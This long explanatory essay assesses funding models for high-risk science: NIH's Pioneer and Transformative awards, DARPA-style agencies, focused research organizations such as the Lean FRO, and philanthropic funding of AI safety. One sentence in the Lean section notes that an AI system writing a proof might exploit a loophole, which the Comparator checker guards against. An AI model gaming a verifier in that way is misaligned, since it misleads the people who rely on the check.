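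Two related programmes followed. The New Innovator Award is for scientists within ten years of their final degree or medical residency who have not yet had a substantial NIH grant. The Transformative Research Award, which began in 2009, supports individuals or teams at any career stage and has no fixed budget limit. Applicants describe the problem, their approach and its potential, but don't need a detailed experimental plan.

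NIH commissioned evaluations of all three from the Science and Technology Policy Institute (STPI), which advises the US government. Anderson, who ran the NIH division responsible for the Pioneer Award, presented STPI's findings on the award's first three years. *Evaluation of the Research Outputs from the 2010-2012 NIH Transformative Research Awards* (Tinkle, Han and colleagues, 2021) covers the Transformative awards.

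| Groups compared | How the groups were alike | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| 35 Pioneer awards and 35 standard grants (Anderson) | Research area, career stage, background and institution | Pioneers published more papers per grant but about the same number per dollar; experts rated their best papers higher |
| 35 Pioneers and 39 HHMI investigators (Anderson) | Both awards put great weight on the person's record | HHMI investigators had more papers and citations, but about the same per dollar; experts rated the two groups' best papers about equally |
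| 57 Transformative awards and 169 standard grants (Tinkle and colleagues) | Length, cost and number of lead scientists | Transformative awards produced more papers and citations, even after adjusting for cost |
| 52 Transformative and 52 Pioneer awards (Tinkle and colleagues) | Both belong to NIH's high-risk programme | Transformative awards had fewer citations in total, but their individual papers had more |

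The most impressive result comes from an expert review of the Pioneers' papers. STPI recruited 94 experts, who completed more than 1,500 reviews without seeing which programme had funded the work. They rated the Pioneers' papers as having more impact and more innovative approaches than papers from the matched standard grants, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

More money might explain the difference, however. The matched grants had about half the Pioneers' combined budget, and the experts saw at most five papers from each scientist, chosen for their presumed impact. A scientist with twice the money writes about twice as many papers and so has more to choose from. If paper quality follows the same bell curve in both groups, the best five of 40 papers will on average be about 0.4 standard deviations better than the best five of 20. Anderson acknowledges that higher funding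 could account for the difference, along with features of the programme such as its flexibility.

STPI also compared the Pioneers with 30 random sets of 64 to 100 standard grants, with each set costing about as much in total as the Pioneers' $87.5 million. This is closer to the choice a funder faces, because the money for 35 Pioneers could have supported about 85 ordinary projects. But STPI did not adjust for the scientists' ability in this comparison, so it could not separate the effect of the award from the effect of giving it to unusually good people.

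The same problem affects the favourable result for the Transformative awards. Many of them had several lead scientists, so STPI matched the groups on features of the grant rather than on personal characteristics such as age or time since a doctorate. The winners may well have been stronger to begin with, and five of the 57 Transformative awards went to scientists who also won a Pioneer Award in those years.

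It is also hard to tell whether these programmes funded riskier work. The Pioneer reviewers could call an approach extremely innovative if it contradicted prevailing wisdom, relied on unproven or very difficult techniques, or combined disciplines in a unique way. A project that combines disciplines is novel but not necessarily risky. A riskier programme should also have more failures. The HHMI study counted flops, but reviewers who read only each scientist's best papers would never see them.

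The scientists' own answers are no more help. All the Transformative winners who responded, and 91% of the Pioneers, agreed that their research had combined ideas in a new way that significantly changed research practice. Yet only 23% of the Transformative winners and 38% of the Pioneers said that it had caused an immediate and significant shift in practices or thinking. The winners do seem to have used their freedom, since 44% in each group said their research plan had changed significantly from their original proposal.

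Tinkle and colleagues found no clear differences between the Transformative and Pioneer winners in the surveys, but only 23 and 32 people responded. If about half of each group agreed with a statement, a survey that small would miss a true difference of 25 percentage points more often than not. The finding therefore doesn't show that the two awards are equally good at supporting transformative work.

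The NIH awards seem to have gone to good scientists who did good research. That is a reasonable use of public money, but a contrarian funder wants to know whether the scientists tried things they would otherwise have avoided. HHMI investigators did not have to change direction, yet experts rated their best work as about as innovative as that of the NIH awardees. This comparison only hints at an answer, but requiring a new direction may add little if a scientist already has secure, flexible funding.

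### Directors who design and cancel programmes

In the example with three grant periods, the scientist avoids the new method because a failure would end the funding. The funder loses nothing by ending it if the money then goes to someone who will use the familiar method. A programme director can resolve this conflict by choosing the new method and paying a team to try it. The project can still fail, but the decision to take the risk is no longer made by a scientist who would lose funding if it did.

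DARPA, the US military's research agency, developed this model after its creation in 1958. Its programme managers usually stay for three to five years. A manager proposes a technical goal, recruits teams from universities and companies, and checks their progress against milestones. George Heilmeier, who directed the agency in the 1970s, wrote a list of questions that managers still use to plan programmes. The questions cover how people solve the problem today, what is new about the proposed approach, who would care if it worked, what it would cost, and which midterm and final tests would show success.

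Those tests require a goal that someone can specify in advance. *Scientific Grant Funding* (Azoulay and Li, 2022) argues that grants are most useful when nobody can describe the desired solution beforehand and much of a discovery's value will go to people other than its inventor. Research contracts suit work with a clear deliverable and a single large customer, as in defence. A DARPA programme falls between a grant and a contract, because the manager sets the goal but often leaves the method open. A long award to a person suits research where nobody can yet set a useful goal.

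DARPA's famous successes include the ARPANET, which became the basis of the internet, and early stealth aircraft. In 2013 DARPA awarded Moderna up to $25 million to develop messenger RNA medicines, seven years before the company's COVID-19 vaccine. In 2004 DARPA held a desert race for self-driving vehicles, and the best entry covered less than eight miles of the course, which was about 140 miles long. When DARPA repeated the race the next year with a bigger prize, five vehicles finished.

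These examples are weak evidence of how well the model works in general, for the same reason that a list of famous grants is. DARPA has also had a large budget for decades and often a military customer ready to buy the results, which a foundation lacks. Its neural network programme of the late 1980s shows a weakness of the model, because the necessary computers were still more than 20 years away. A director who followed the rules and cancelled that work after disappointing tests would have made a mistake.

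The evidence is better for ARPA-E, which applies the model to energy, because researchers have compared its projects with others. A 2017 assessment by the US National Academies found that about a quarter of its projects had received follow-on funding, about half had led to journal papers and about 13% had produced patents. The assessors saw no need to reform the agency, but thought it too early to expect it to have transformed the energy system.

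In a 2020 Nature Energy study, Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues compared 25 start-ups that ARPA-E funded in 2010 with rejected applicants and other clean-energy start-ups. The funded companies had a clear advantage in patents over every comparison group. They did better commercially than rejected applicants, but not significantly better than other clean-energy start-ups. ARPA-E may have helped companies invent things without solving the problem of getting them to market. But with only 25 companies, one huge success could have changed the commercial result, and a hits-based funder cares most about such successes.

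The United Kingdom and Germany have built their own versions. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began work in 2023 with £800 million. Its programme directors set ambitious technical goals, such as cutting the cost of AI hardware a thousandfold, and fund several approaches to each. The law that created ARIA prevents the government from closing it for ten years, which gives the agency some of the security that HHMI gives its scientists.

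Germany founded its Federal Agency for Breakthrough Innovation (SPRIND) in 2019. SPRIND often starts several teams on the same problem and drops some of them at each stage. It also tests expensive ideas in steps. For example, before building a wind turbine about 300 metres tall in Brandenburg, it put up a mast of the same height to measure the wind.

ARIA and SPRIND have published mainly about the programmes they have started, the teams they have funded and early technical progress. This shows that they can set up projects, often faster than an ordinary ministry, but not that their projects achieve more. Tinkle and colleagues estimate that it takes a decade or more to know whether research is transformative. ARIA and most of SPRIND's projects are far too young to judge by that standard.

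### Designs that could settle the question

The existing evaluations share several weaknesses. The groups are small, very successful projects are rare, and the funders chose the winners because they expected them to do well. Short follow-up can also miss discoveries that become important much later, and Tinkle and colleagues counted results only until a year after each award ended. In the 1960s, researchers on a project supported by the National Science Foundation discovered a heat-loving bacterium in the hot springs of Yellowstone National Park. Azoulay and Li point out that the bacterium became essential in the 1980s to the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA that transformed biology.

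Comparing winners with finalists who narrowly missed out partly addresses the selection problem. For the New Innovator Award, STPI compared 115 winners with 120 applicants who had scored well in review but received no award. Both groups wanted the award and impressed the reviewers, so they should be more alike than winners and ordinary grantees. But the winners may still have been better, since the reviewers chose them for some reason.

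A sharper version compares only applicants just above and just below the cut-off, where small differences in rank mean little. Sabrina Howell (2017) did this with a US Department of Energy grant scheme for small companies. Azoulay and Li report that an early-stage grant roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital. The method needs many applicants near the cut-off, and it shows the effect of a grant on them, not on the strongest candidates or those most reviewers dislike.

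Random assignment among finalists would be better still. A funder could choose twice as many good candidates as it can fund and draw the winners by lot. Suppose 30% of the finalists without an award would publish a paper among the most-cited 1% within ten years, and the award raises this to 45%. A trial would need about 160 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the New Innovator Award's early rate of about 38 winners a year, making enough awards would take a little over four years, followed by a ten-year wait for the last winners' results.

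Such a trial would show whether the award works, but not why, because the winners would receive money, prestige and freedom together. To isolate the effect of freedom, the funder would have to give everyone the same amount of money and vary the terms. Azoulay proposes telling a random group of NIH grantees at the start that they need not file yearly progress reports and should follow their research wherever it leads. This would cost little and be fairly easy to organise.

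Azoulay also proposes telling randomly chosen grantees, when they win, that their grants will last one to five years longer than planned. NIH has long extended some grants through a scheme called MERIT, but it was open only to applicants with scores in the top 2%. Azoulay knew of no rigorous evaluation of it, and wonders whether people so good at impressing reviewers are the ones the ordinary system holds back. The random extensions would be expensive and would add money as well as time. A funder could avoid this by spreading the same total over a longer period for some grantees, although those grantees would then have less to spend each year.

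Azoulay expects these trials to take one grant cycle. That is long enough to see whether scientists choose different projects, but usually too short to see whether the projects succeed.

Directors are harder to test because an agency has so few of them. If eight directors each run ten projects, one outstanding director could account for most of the success, so the 80 projects are not independent tests of the model. A more practical experiment would test directors' decisions to cancel projects. When directors decide to stop a group of projects, the agency could pick a few at random and fund them for another two years. If hardly any recovered, the directors' decisions would look sound, but if several did, the agency would have evidence that it gives up too early.

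## Building a focused research organization

A focused research organization (FRO) is a time-limited nonprofit, run like a start-up, that builds one tool, dataset or method for other researchers to use. Adam Marblestone and Sam Rodriques proposed FROs in a 2020 memo for the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank. They had developed the idea at MIT with Andrew Payne and others, according to the MIT Media Lab's *Former MIT researchers advance a new model for innovation*. Payne recalls that their work on brain mapping made them wonder which similar projects were going unfunded.

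In 2021 Marblestone and Anastasia Gamick founded Convergent Research, a nonprofit that creates and oversees FROs. It reports raising almost $400 million from more than 30 funders, including Coefficient Giving. The NSF spent less than that on nearly 5,000 small exploratory grants over 16 years. Convergent has put its money into about a dozen projects, so a poor choice costs it far more than a poor choice of grant cost the NSF.

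### Which work fits

[C]Worthy, one of Convergent's FROs, builds open software to measure how much carbon dioxide the ocean absorbs when people try to increase the amount. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Focused Research Organization to Quantify Ocean Carbon* explains why nobody else was likely to build it. The engineering was too big for a single university laboratory and too complex for a loose collaboration between several. A company could not have made enough money to attract venture capital, because the software would be free.

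Marblestone offers a test in *NSF Plans to Supercharge FRO-style Independent Labs*, a December 2025 interview from the Federation of American Scientists. If an existing institution could do the work with more money, it probably doesn't need an FRO. A plan to investigate a question or "solve a general area" is also unsuitable for an FRO. Founders should be able to say what they will build, how much better it will be than existing tools, and how it will reach many users. "Make protein analysis 100 times cheaper" is a suitable goal because outsiders can check whether it has been met.

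In *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward*, Marblestone, Gamick and colleagues (2025) roughly estimate that science has perhaps 100 to 200 gaps of this kind. In *Announcing our new collaboration with ARIA as an Activation Partner* (2025), Convergent estimated about 100 by assuming 20 fundamental fields with a few bottlenecks each. Filling 100 gaps at $20–50 million each would cost $2–5 billion.

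### From founder to closure

Scientists rarely write plans for FROs unprompted, because they have experiments to run and usually nowhere to send such a plan. Convergent therefore interviews researchers about what holds their field back, commissions reports and sometimes invites proposals. A British call drew nearly 100 applications, and Convergent chose five founding teams for a six-month residency to develop their ideas.

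Outside experts have reviewed all of Convergent's FROs, but Marblestone says a committee should not design them. He suggests that a programme director with real authority might be better at finding ideas that lack consensus. Reviewers would advise, as they do at ARPA-E, but not have the final say.

A typical FRO has 10–30 full-time staff and a budget of $20–50 million for three to seven years. At the midpoint of each range, $35 million for 20 people over five years comes to $350,000 per person per year, including equipment. That is enough to hire experienced engineers, though FROs struggle to match the pay at the largest technology companies for some senior posts. Many founders have never managed a large team, so Convergent recommends executive coaches and early hires from industry.

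Each FRO follows a roadmap of technical milestones. Convergent first copied DARPA's practice of writing specific, quantitative goals into contracts, but found that nobody could predict the right milestones years ahead. It now advises FROs to keep a clear final aim, set a few points at which they might abandon the project, and revise their near-term goals several times a year.

Convergent tries to raise most of the budget at the start because it is hard to find more money halfway through. This protects the team, but it also commits the funder before anyone knows whether the technology will work. Convergent would like to start some projects with only enough money to work on the first problems. Suppose a funder plans ten FROs at $30 million each, and four of them have a fatal technical flaw. If a first stage costing $3 million exposed three of the four, stopping those three would save $81 million,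 nearly enough for three more FROs.

The original proposal was for five years of funding, after which the FRO would close or turn into something else. Rodriques now thinks three or seven years is fine if the mission requires it. Convergent asks each FRO to plan early for a permanent home for its work, which could be a foundation, a government body or a company. By December 2025 a few had become new nonprofits, and Marblestone expected the first major commercial spin-offs soon. The fixed term limits what the first funder pays, but software and datasets still need maintenance after it ends, so someone else must pay for that.

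### Results from Convergent's portfolio

Marblestone and colleagues list what each FRO had achieved by autumn 2025. The table covers five of them, and its last column gives the evidence that would show whether each FRO's tool had met its larger purpose.

| FRO | Aim | Reported result | Evidence still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| E11 Bio | Cut the cost of mapping brain wiring a hundredfold | A method that traces neurons by enlarging tissue, labelling cells with many colours and applying machine learning | The cost of mapping a whole mammalian brain |
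| Parallel Squared Technology Institute | Make protein analysis of single cells 100 times cheaper and more accurate | More than 27 times as many samples analysed in parallel, with better quality | The full cost per cell in other laboratories |
| Cultivarium | Let researchers grow and engineer any microbe | Software that predicts growth recipes from a genome, and a tool for recording laboratory techniques | The number of new microbes that outsiders have grown with it |
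| EvE Bio | Map how approved drugs act on human receptor proteins | The largest public dataset of its kind | A new use for a drug, or a side effect avoided |
| Forest Neurotech | Image and alter brain activity with minimally invasive ultrasound | The first images of human brain activity made with ultrasound on a chip | A benefit to patients |

These are respectable results for organisations that are only a few years old, but Convergent's own staff chose and described them. The figure for Parallel Squared shows why outside checks would help. Marblestone and colleagues write that the institute increased the number of samples it can run in parallel, while in the interview Marblestone says it improved "cost-performance" by 27 times, which is a different claim. If the step that now runs in parallel accounted for 80% of the original cost and nothing else became cheaper, the total cost would fall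 to 0.2 + 0.8/27, or about 23% of the original, a little over a fourfold saving.

Most of the results are also things the FROs have made, and they give little evidence of how other people have used them. Convergent defines true success as a "scaled revolution" across an entire field, comparable to the effect of cheap DNA sequencing on biology. Only one of its FROs has a strong claim to have contributed to a change that large.

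### How much credit the Lean FRO deserves

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians can write proofs for a computer to check. Its kernel, a small program of about 8,000 lines, tests every step. In November 2026 Lean checked a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Anthropic's AI model Claude had found the proof with the mathematician Levent Alpöge, and Lean's community certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines long, far more than any person could read, so mathematicians' confidence in it depends on Lean and on whether the theorem was stated correctly.

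Lean is ten years older than the Lean FRO. Leonardo de Moura started it at Microsoft in 2013, according to the FRO's history of the project. By 2021 volunteers had made more than 10,000 contributions to Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, and had used Lean to check a difficult recent theorem by Peter Scholze, one of the world's leading mathematicians. Volunteers finished moving Mathlib to the current version of Lean in July 2023, the month the FRO launched.

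The FRO took over work that volunteers and academics had little reason to do. De Moura (2026) reports in *The State of Lean* that the FRO replaced the compiler, cut the memory needed to open Mathlib from six gigabytes to three, and added grind, a tool that fills in routine steps of a proof. Mathlib now uses grind more than 2,800 times. De Moura also describes Comparator, a program that checks whether a proof establishes exactly the claimed statement using only permitted assumptions. This check is very important when an AI system wrote the proof and might have exploited a loophole.

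Outsiders still contributed a lot after 2023. The most successful update of 2025 reduced the computation Lean needed to build Mathlib by 9.7%, and an outside contributor, Jovan Gerbscheid, was responsible for 8.1 percentage points of that.

The FRO's total cost is not public, but a rough estimate is possible. The financier Alex Gerko gave it $5 million in 2025 to pay a team of five for three years, or about $333,000 per person per year. At that rate, the FRO's 19 members would cost about $32 million over five years. The true figure is probably lower, since the FRO is unlikely to have started with 19 people.

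It is harder to say what would have happened without that money. Other proof checkers existed. A reader of Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) pointed out that Thomas Hales had used older ones to verify his proof of the Kepler conjecture about stacking spheres. Technology companies might also have paid for the improvements once they needed them. Amazon, where de Moura also works, made the largest donation in the FRO's history in July 2026. But the Simons and Sloan foundations and the philanthropist Richard Merkin provided the first funding in July 2023, a year before Google DeepMind's success with Lean at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Companies acting alone might have kept their improvements private.

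The funders probably made Lean faster and more reliable a year or more earlier than it would otherwise have been, just as AI developers were starting to depend on it. AI systems use Lean to test their attempted proofs, so this may have sped up the discoveries as well as the checking. That is an excellent return on about $32 million. But most of the credit for the Riemann proof belongs to Alpöge, to Claude's developers, and to the people who built Lean and Mathlib in the preceding decade.

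Lean was also a much safer choice than a typical contrarian bet. It had a working product, an experienced leader and thousands of enthusiastic users who knew its flaws. Scholze and other prominent mathematicians had already shown that it could handle modern research, so the funders only had to believe that better engineering would make it more useful.

### Public money

Governments have begun to copy the model. In December 2025, the NSF announced a programme called Tech Labs to let teams work without repeatedly stopping to apply for grants, and asked for public comments (NSF, 2025). It later renamed the programme X-Labs, and on 14 May 2026 it said it would invest up to $1.5 billion over ten years, as MeriTalk reported.

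Teams first compete for "Phase 0" planning contracts of up to $1.5 million, and the best can then win "Phase 1" awards of up to $50 million a year, according to SamSearch's *NSF Commits $1.5B to X-Labs for Innovative Technology Development*. The program's budget averages $150 million a year, enough for only three laboratories at the maximum rate. The NSF pays teams when they meet milestones and uses flexible contracts that avoid many of the rules for ordinary grants.

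The first two topics were scientific instruments and quantum systems. In September 2026 the NSF added three more, covering AI for physical systems, the link between biological sequences and their functions, and the physical limits of computing. On 7 December 2026 the NSF announced that it intended to give Phase 0 awards to seven teams working on instruments. One is Theia Labs, a Convergent project to map proteins and sugars inside tissue. Another is based at MIT, although the programme is meant to offer an alternative to universities.

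The NSF wants X-Labs teams to produce commercially viable platforms that private investors will pay to expand, whereas an FRO on Convergent's model exists to make things that investors won't pay for. Rodriques urged the NSF to include work that is far from commercial or intended as a public good, because the private sector already does the rest fairly well. If the NSF chooses mainly by commercial promise, some of its money will go to projects that could have raised venture capital.

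In Britain, Convergent launched two FROs in April 2026 with ARIA, the government agency for ambitious research. ARIA's *Designing organisations for unsolved problems* (2026) lists initial awards of £14 million for Meridial and £7 million for Echo Labs. Meridial is building a microscope to follow connections between brain cells in living animals. Echo Labs is using ecosystem measurements and machine learning to forecast how ecosystems will change. Echo Labs' award is well below Convergent's usual minimum of $20 million, so it may soon have to raise more money halfway through its work.

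### Criticisms and replies

The objection that FROs take money from universities has become more serious now that public agencies fund FROs. R&D World's *NSF bets $1.5B on X-Labs initiative to fund generational breakthrough* reports that the NSF announced X-Labs while it was awarding grants more slowly and facing a proposed budget cut of more than half. X-Labs would take $150 million a year, which is under 2% of a budget of roughly $9 billion but would be nearly 4% if Congress cut that budget by 55%.

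Supporters reply that FROs should add to existing research, not replace it. Marblestone and colleagues say that most science doesn't need an FRO and that university researchers would be the main users of many of the tools FROs build. This is a reasonable argument for having some FROs, but an agency with a fixed budget still can't pay for a new programme without spending less on something else. Private donors face the same choice, although some of Convergent's funders might never have supported ordinary university grants.

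Critics also worry that an FRO fixes its goals too early. In its first roadmap, for example, Lean FRO planned to measure and reduce the "overhead factor", the length of a proof in Lean divided by its length in ordinary prose. This ratio was often above 20, and people had to write the extra lines by hand. Three years later AI could write them, so the length mattered much less. In September 2026 the FRO switched from yearly plans to six-month ones because the field was changing too fast. It also decided not to build a debugger that users had often requested, because AI agents were already good at finding bugs.

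Revising goals solves this problem but makes failure harder to recognise, because a team can replace any goal it is about to miss. A funder can guard against this by fixing the final aim and the conditions for stopping, while leaving the team free to change its short-term plans. Publishing the old goals alongside the new ones would also let outsiders see what the team had given up.

The most serious of these criticisms is that FROs lack independent evaluation. Nearly all the evidence about them comes from people who invented, run or promote them. Rodriques acknowledges that the model is "still an experiment, or really many experiments", but these experiments have no comparison groups. Convergent and ARIA could create a small comparison group by following the three residency teams that did not launch in April 2026 and the strongest rejected applicants. If those teams built much the same tools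 elsewhere, the FRO format would have added little.

Even a good evaluation would take time. If each FRO has a 10% chance of producing a hit, ten of them have a 35% chance of producing none. One success, such as Lean, is therefore compatible with a wide range of success rates. An evaluator could learn more, and sooner, by checking whether independent laboratories use each tool, what it costs them, and what they would otherwise use.

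### Contrarian ideas that an FRO can serve

An FRO needs a known bottleneck, so someone must already have a good idea of what to build. This rules out many contrarian ideas at the stage when they most need support. Marshall and Warren's theory about ulcers, for example, needed a few cheap experiments, and a staff of 20 engineers would have added little. A theorist looking for a new approach to an old problem needs time and freedom, which an FRO's schedule would restrict.

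A focused research organization (FRO) is much more useful when people disagree about a theory because they lack the means to test it. During the argument over continental drift, geologists lacked a survey of the ocean floor, which would have been a good project for an FRO. The survey required coordinated engineering, had a result that anyone could check, and would have been valuable whether or not the continents moved. ImageNet similarly gave supporters and critics of neural networks the same test.

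The common-sense database Cyc also had a dedicated team and a concrete product, but it carried a much greater risk. The product was valuable mainly if the disputed theory was right, so good engineering could not rescue the project if the theory was wrong.

A tool's expected value depends heavily on whether it would still be useful if the theory behind it were false. Suppose a focused research organization (FRO) costs $30 million and builds a tool for a theory that has a 2% chance of being true. If the tool is worthless when the theory is false, it must be worth $1.5 billion when the theory is true to break even. If it would still be worth $20 million to other researchers when the theory is false, it needs to be worth only about $520 million when the theory is true. A contrarian funder should therefore use FROs mainly for tools that the theory's opponents would also want, and fund cheaper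 research first when only the theory's supporters would use the tool.

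## What has been funded in AI safety and what became of it

Philanthropists began paying for research on the risks of advanced AI when most AI researchers dismissed the subject. They expect to spend well over $1 billion on it in 2026, about a decade later. The field now includes alignment research, tests for dangerous abilities, protection of AI models against theft and misuse, and training for people who want to work on these problems.

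### Joining another donor's programme

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. Elon Musk funded a $10 million research programme at FLI that year, and Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 to the programme's first round of grants. According to Tegmark's *And the winners are…* (2015), reviewers considered almost 300 proposals and chose 37 teams to share about $7 million over three years.

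Open Philanthropy joined partly to influence which proposals won grants. Dario Amodei, then one of its scientific advisers and now the head of Anthropic, sat on the review panel and argued for 11 proposals in the first round. Ten of them advanced, probably because of his support, and four won grants.

Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reports that about eight of the 37 projects had been below the cut-off before the extra money arrived, and that six of those eight had gone fairly well in their first year. But FLI would have run the programme anyway, so Open Philanthropy thought its money had probably made little difference to the growth of the field. It had also become more worried that researchers would describe their existing work as AI safety to get a grant, a danger that grows with the amount of money on offer.

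### The grants to MIRI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was a much more contrarian choice. It was founded in 2000 and had worked full-time on technical research since 2013, outside mainstream academia. Its "Agent Foundations" programme used mathematics to study how an ideal reasoning system should think and make decisions, without assuming the system would resemble existing AI.

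In 2016 Open Philanthropy reviewed five of MIRI's recent results with four technical advisers and eight outside academics. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research. The reviewers found most of the work difficult but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to one to three years' work by "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student". The advisers agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

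Open Philanthropy decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, but gave MIRI $500,000. It doubted its own assessment, because few people were qualified to judge the work and the adviser who had thought about the subject longest, Paul Christiano, tended to be the most optimistic. MIRI was also unlikely to get much money from conventional funders, and Open Philanthropy wanted someone in the field to look for ways that standard approaches could go wrong. It also intended part of the grant as recognition of MIRI's early writing on the alignment problem and the time its staff had spent on the review.

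MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. This may have been true, but it left Open Philanthropy with no good way to tell whether MIRI had made such progress. Open Philanthropy warned that it was unlikely to keep renewing its support after two or three years without a stronger case for the research.

A year later, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* attributes the change largely to one highly regarded machine-learning researcher, who had reviewed MIRI's research on logical induction and praised it strongly. Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Most of the advisers still disagreed with the reviewer, but Open Philanthropy now thought there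 was a much stronger case that the research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". This is hits-based reasoning, and it resembles a golden ticket because one reviewer's enthusiasm outweighed the doubts of several others.

Open Philanthropy then made two more grants to MIRI. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) records $2,652,500 over two years. In 2020 MIRI received $7,703,750 over two years, its largest grant at the time. Together with the rest of the 2019 grant, this covered roughly 60% of its expected budget, according to MIRI (2020). A committee set both amounts by combining its members' judgements, and Open Philanthropy said it saw the pros and cons much as before. The 2020 grant was 15 times the size of Open Philanthropy's first grant to MIRI, although the 2017 review was the only major new evidence Open Philanthropy had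 described.

MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists Open Philanthropy's total contributions as $14,758,050. So far, this money has not produced a hit in Agent Foundations. MIRI focused mainly on technical research until about 2022, but has since turned to warning the public and governments about the race to build superintelligence (MIRI, 2025). It had not solved the problems it set out to study when it made this change.

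However, MIRI has more money than ever. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports $1.8 million from about 350 donors and $1.6 million in matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Dustin Moskovitz then gave $10 million, and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million. These gifts came after MIRI changed its purpose, so they don't show that donors now think the earlier research was worthwhile.

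### How the field gained large funders

Supporting MIRI carried a risk to AI safety's reputation. In 2016 Open Philanthropy wrote that MIRI's undiplomatic style had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem, or afraid of being associated with MIRI if they worked on it. The FLI programme probably helped counter this, because it paid established academics. By 2017 its grantees had published 43 peer-reviewed papers, and the NSF had included similar language in a call for proposals after contacting Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at Berkeley.

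*A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a 2026 analysis of grants and other events in the field, reports that Open Philanthropy's spending on technical safety rose from $1.2 million in 2015 to $43.2 million in 2017, though $30 million of the 2017 total was a single grant to OpenAI. Spending peaked at $81.7 million in 2021. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, backed by a cryptocurrency exchange, announced plans to give away about $160 million. It had paid out only $18.7 million in identifiable AI safety grants when the exchange collapsed that November.

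ChatGPT appeared in the same month, and the field grew much faster afterwards. AI safety papers posted online rose from 427 in 2022 to 3,813 in 2025, according to the same analysis. Governments in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia set up AI safety institutes. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an early line of safety research, became a standard way for companies to train chatbots using people's ratings of their answers.

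The timing suggests progress in AI did more than philanthropy to change researchers' minds. The early grants still mattered because they had helped support people who already understood the problem when governments and companies wanted to hire them. Canadian support for neural network research had a similar effect before 2012.

### Who pays now

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and field-building (recruiting, training and connecting people who work on AI safety). In September 2026, its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) said the year's total was on track to exceed $1 billion, including $352 million committed in August. Staff wanted to act quickly because they thought transformative AI might be only a few years away. They also expected a wave of new donors and wanted organisations to be ready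 to use the money.

The table gives estimates for six private funders from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which its authors updated in November.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | How it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Staff find most of the grants themselves |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Advises wealthy donors and runs its own funds |
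| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Uses the S-process |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Supports mainly academic research |
| Manifund | $6 million | $8 million | Runs regranting and an open funding platform |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | Owns a large stake in OpenAI; had not published its list of AI grants by November |

British public funding is also substantial. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts about $159 million for the UK AI Security Institute and its predecessor taskforce, and $74 million for ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme. These sums cover several years, so they are not comparable with the annual figures in the table.

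Coefficient Giving accounts for about 72% of the 2025 money from the 13 private funders on Manifund's list, and 54% of the expected total for 2026. Its dominance seems to be shrinking, but several of the other funders also draw on the fortune of Moskovitz, who pays for much of Coefficient Giving's work. He supplied $29 million of the $63 million in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round. Different people chose those grants, so the field has more independent grant evaluators than independent donors.

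### Why the totals differ

Published totals differ partly because they cover different things. For 2025, Coefficient Giving's public database lists $324 million from its fund for transformative AI and $85 million from a fund for other opportunities to reduce global catastrophic risks. Manifund adds the two for a total of $409 million, but Coefficient Giving's own figure of $351 million covers only technical safety, security and field-building. The gap is larger for 2024. The database showed only about $28 million under technical safety, while Coefficient Giving reports $168 million for all three areas.

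The database is also incomplete. By November 2026 it listed about $287 million from the two funds for that year, less than Coefficient Giving had committed in August alone. Manifund found that the database left out three grants together worth more than $240 million. Some of the money in such totals hasn't been paid out yet, because a funder may count all of a multi-year grant when it promises the money.

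Adding up funders' totals can count the same money twice. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, for example, is a pooled fund with contributions from Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, OpenAI and others, so only part of it is public money. Adding grantees' announcements to these totals can cause the same problem. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announces money from several funders already counted in other totals, including Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

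*SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) estimates that about $29 million of the $34 million the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended that year went to AI, and the rest to other causes.

### From Timaeus to Resolution

Timaeus, a small alignment research group, started in 2023 with about $140,000 in grants. It studies alignment using singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how models such as neural networks learn. Few alignment researchers were working on the theory when Timaeus started.

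In June 2026 Timaeus joined researchers from the UK AI Security Institute to form a nonprofit called Resolution. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, leads it. He had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and helped establish RLHF. Daniel Murfet, who had given up a tenured post in mathematics to work on singular learning theory, came from Timaeus. The founders planned to have 40–80 staff within two years and to raise an initial $100–150 million.

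Resolution seeks principled reasons to believe that an AI system will remain aligned in untested situations. Its founders argue that AI companies mostly fix problems as they find them, without learning when their methods will fail. Resolution will pursue several kinds of theory alongside experiments and use AI to automate much of the research. Its founders acknowledge that every one of these bets could fail.

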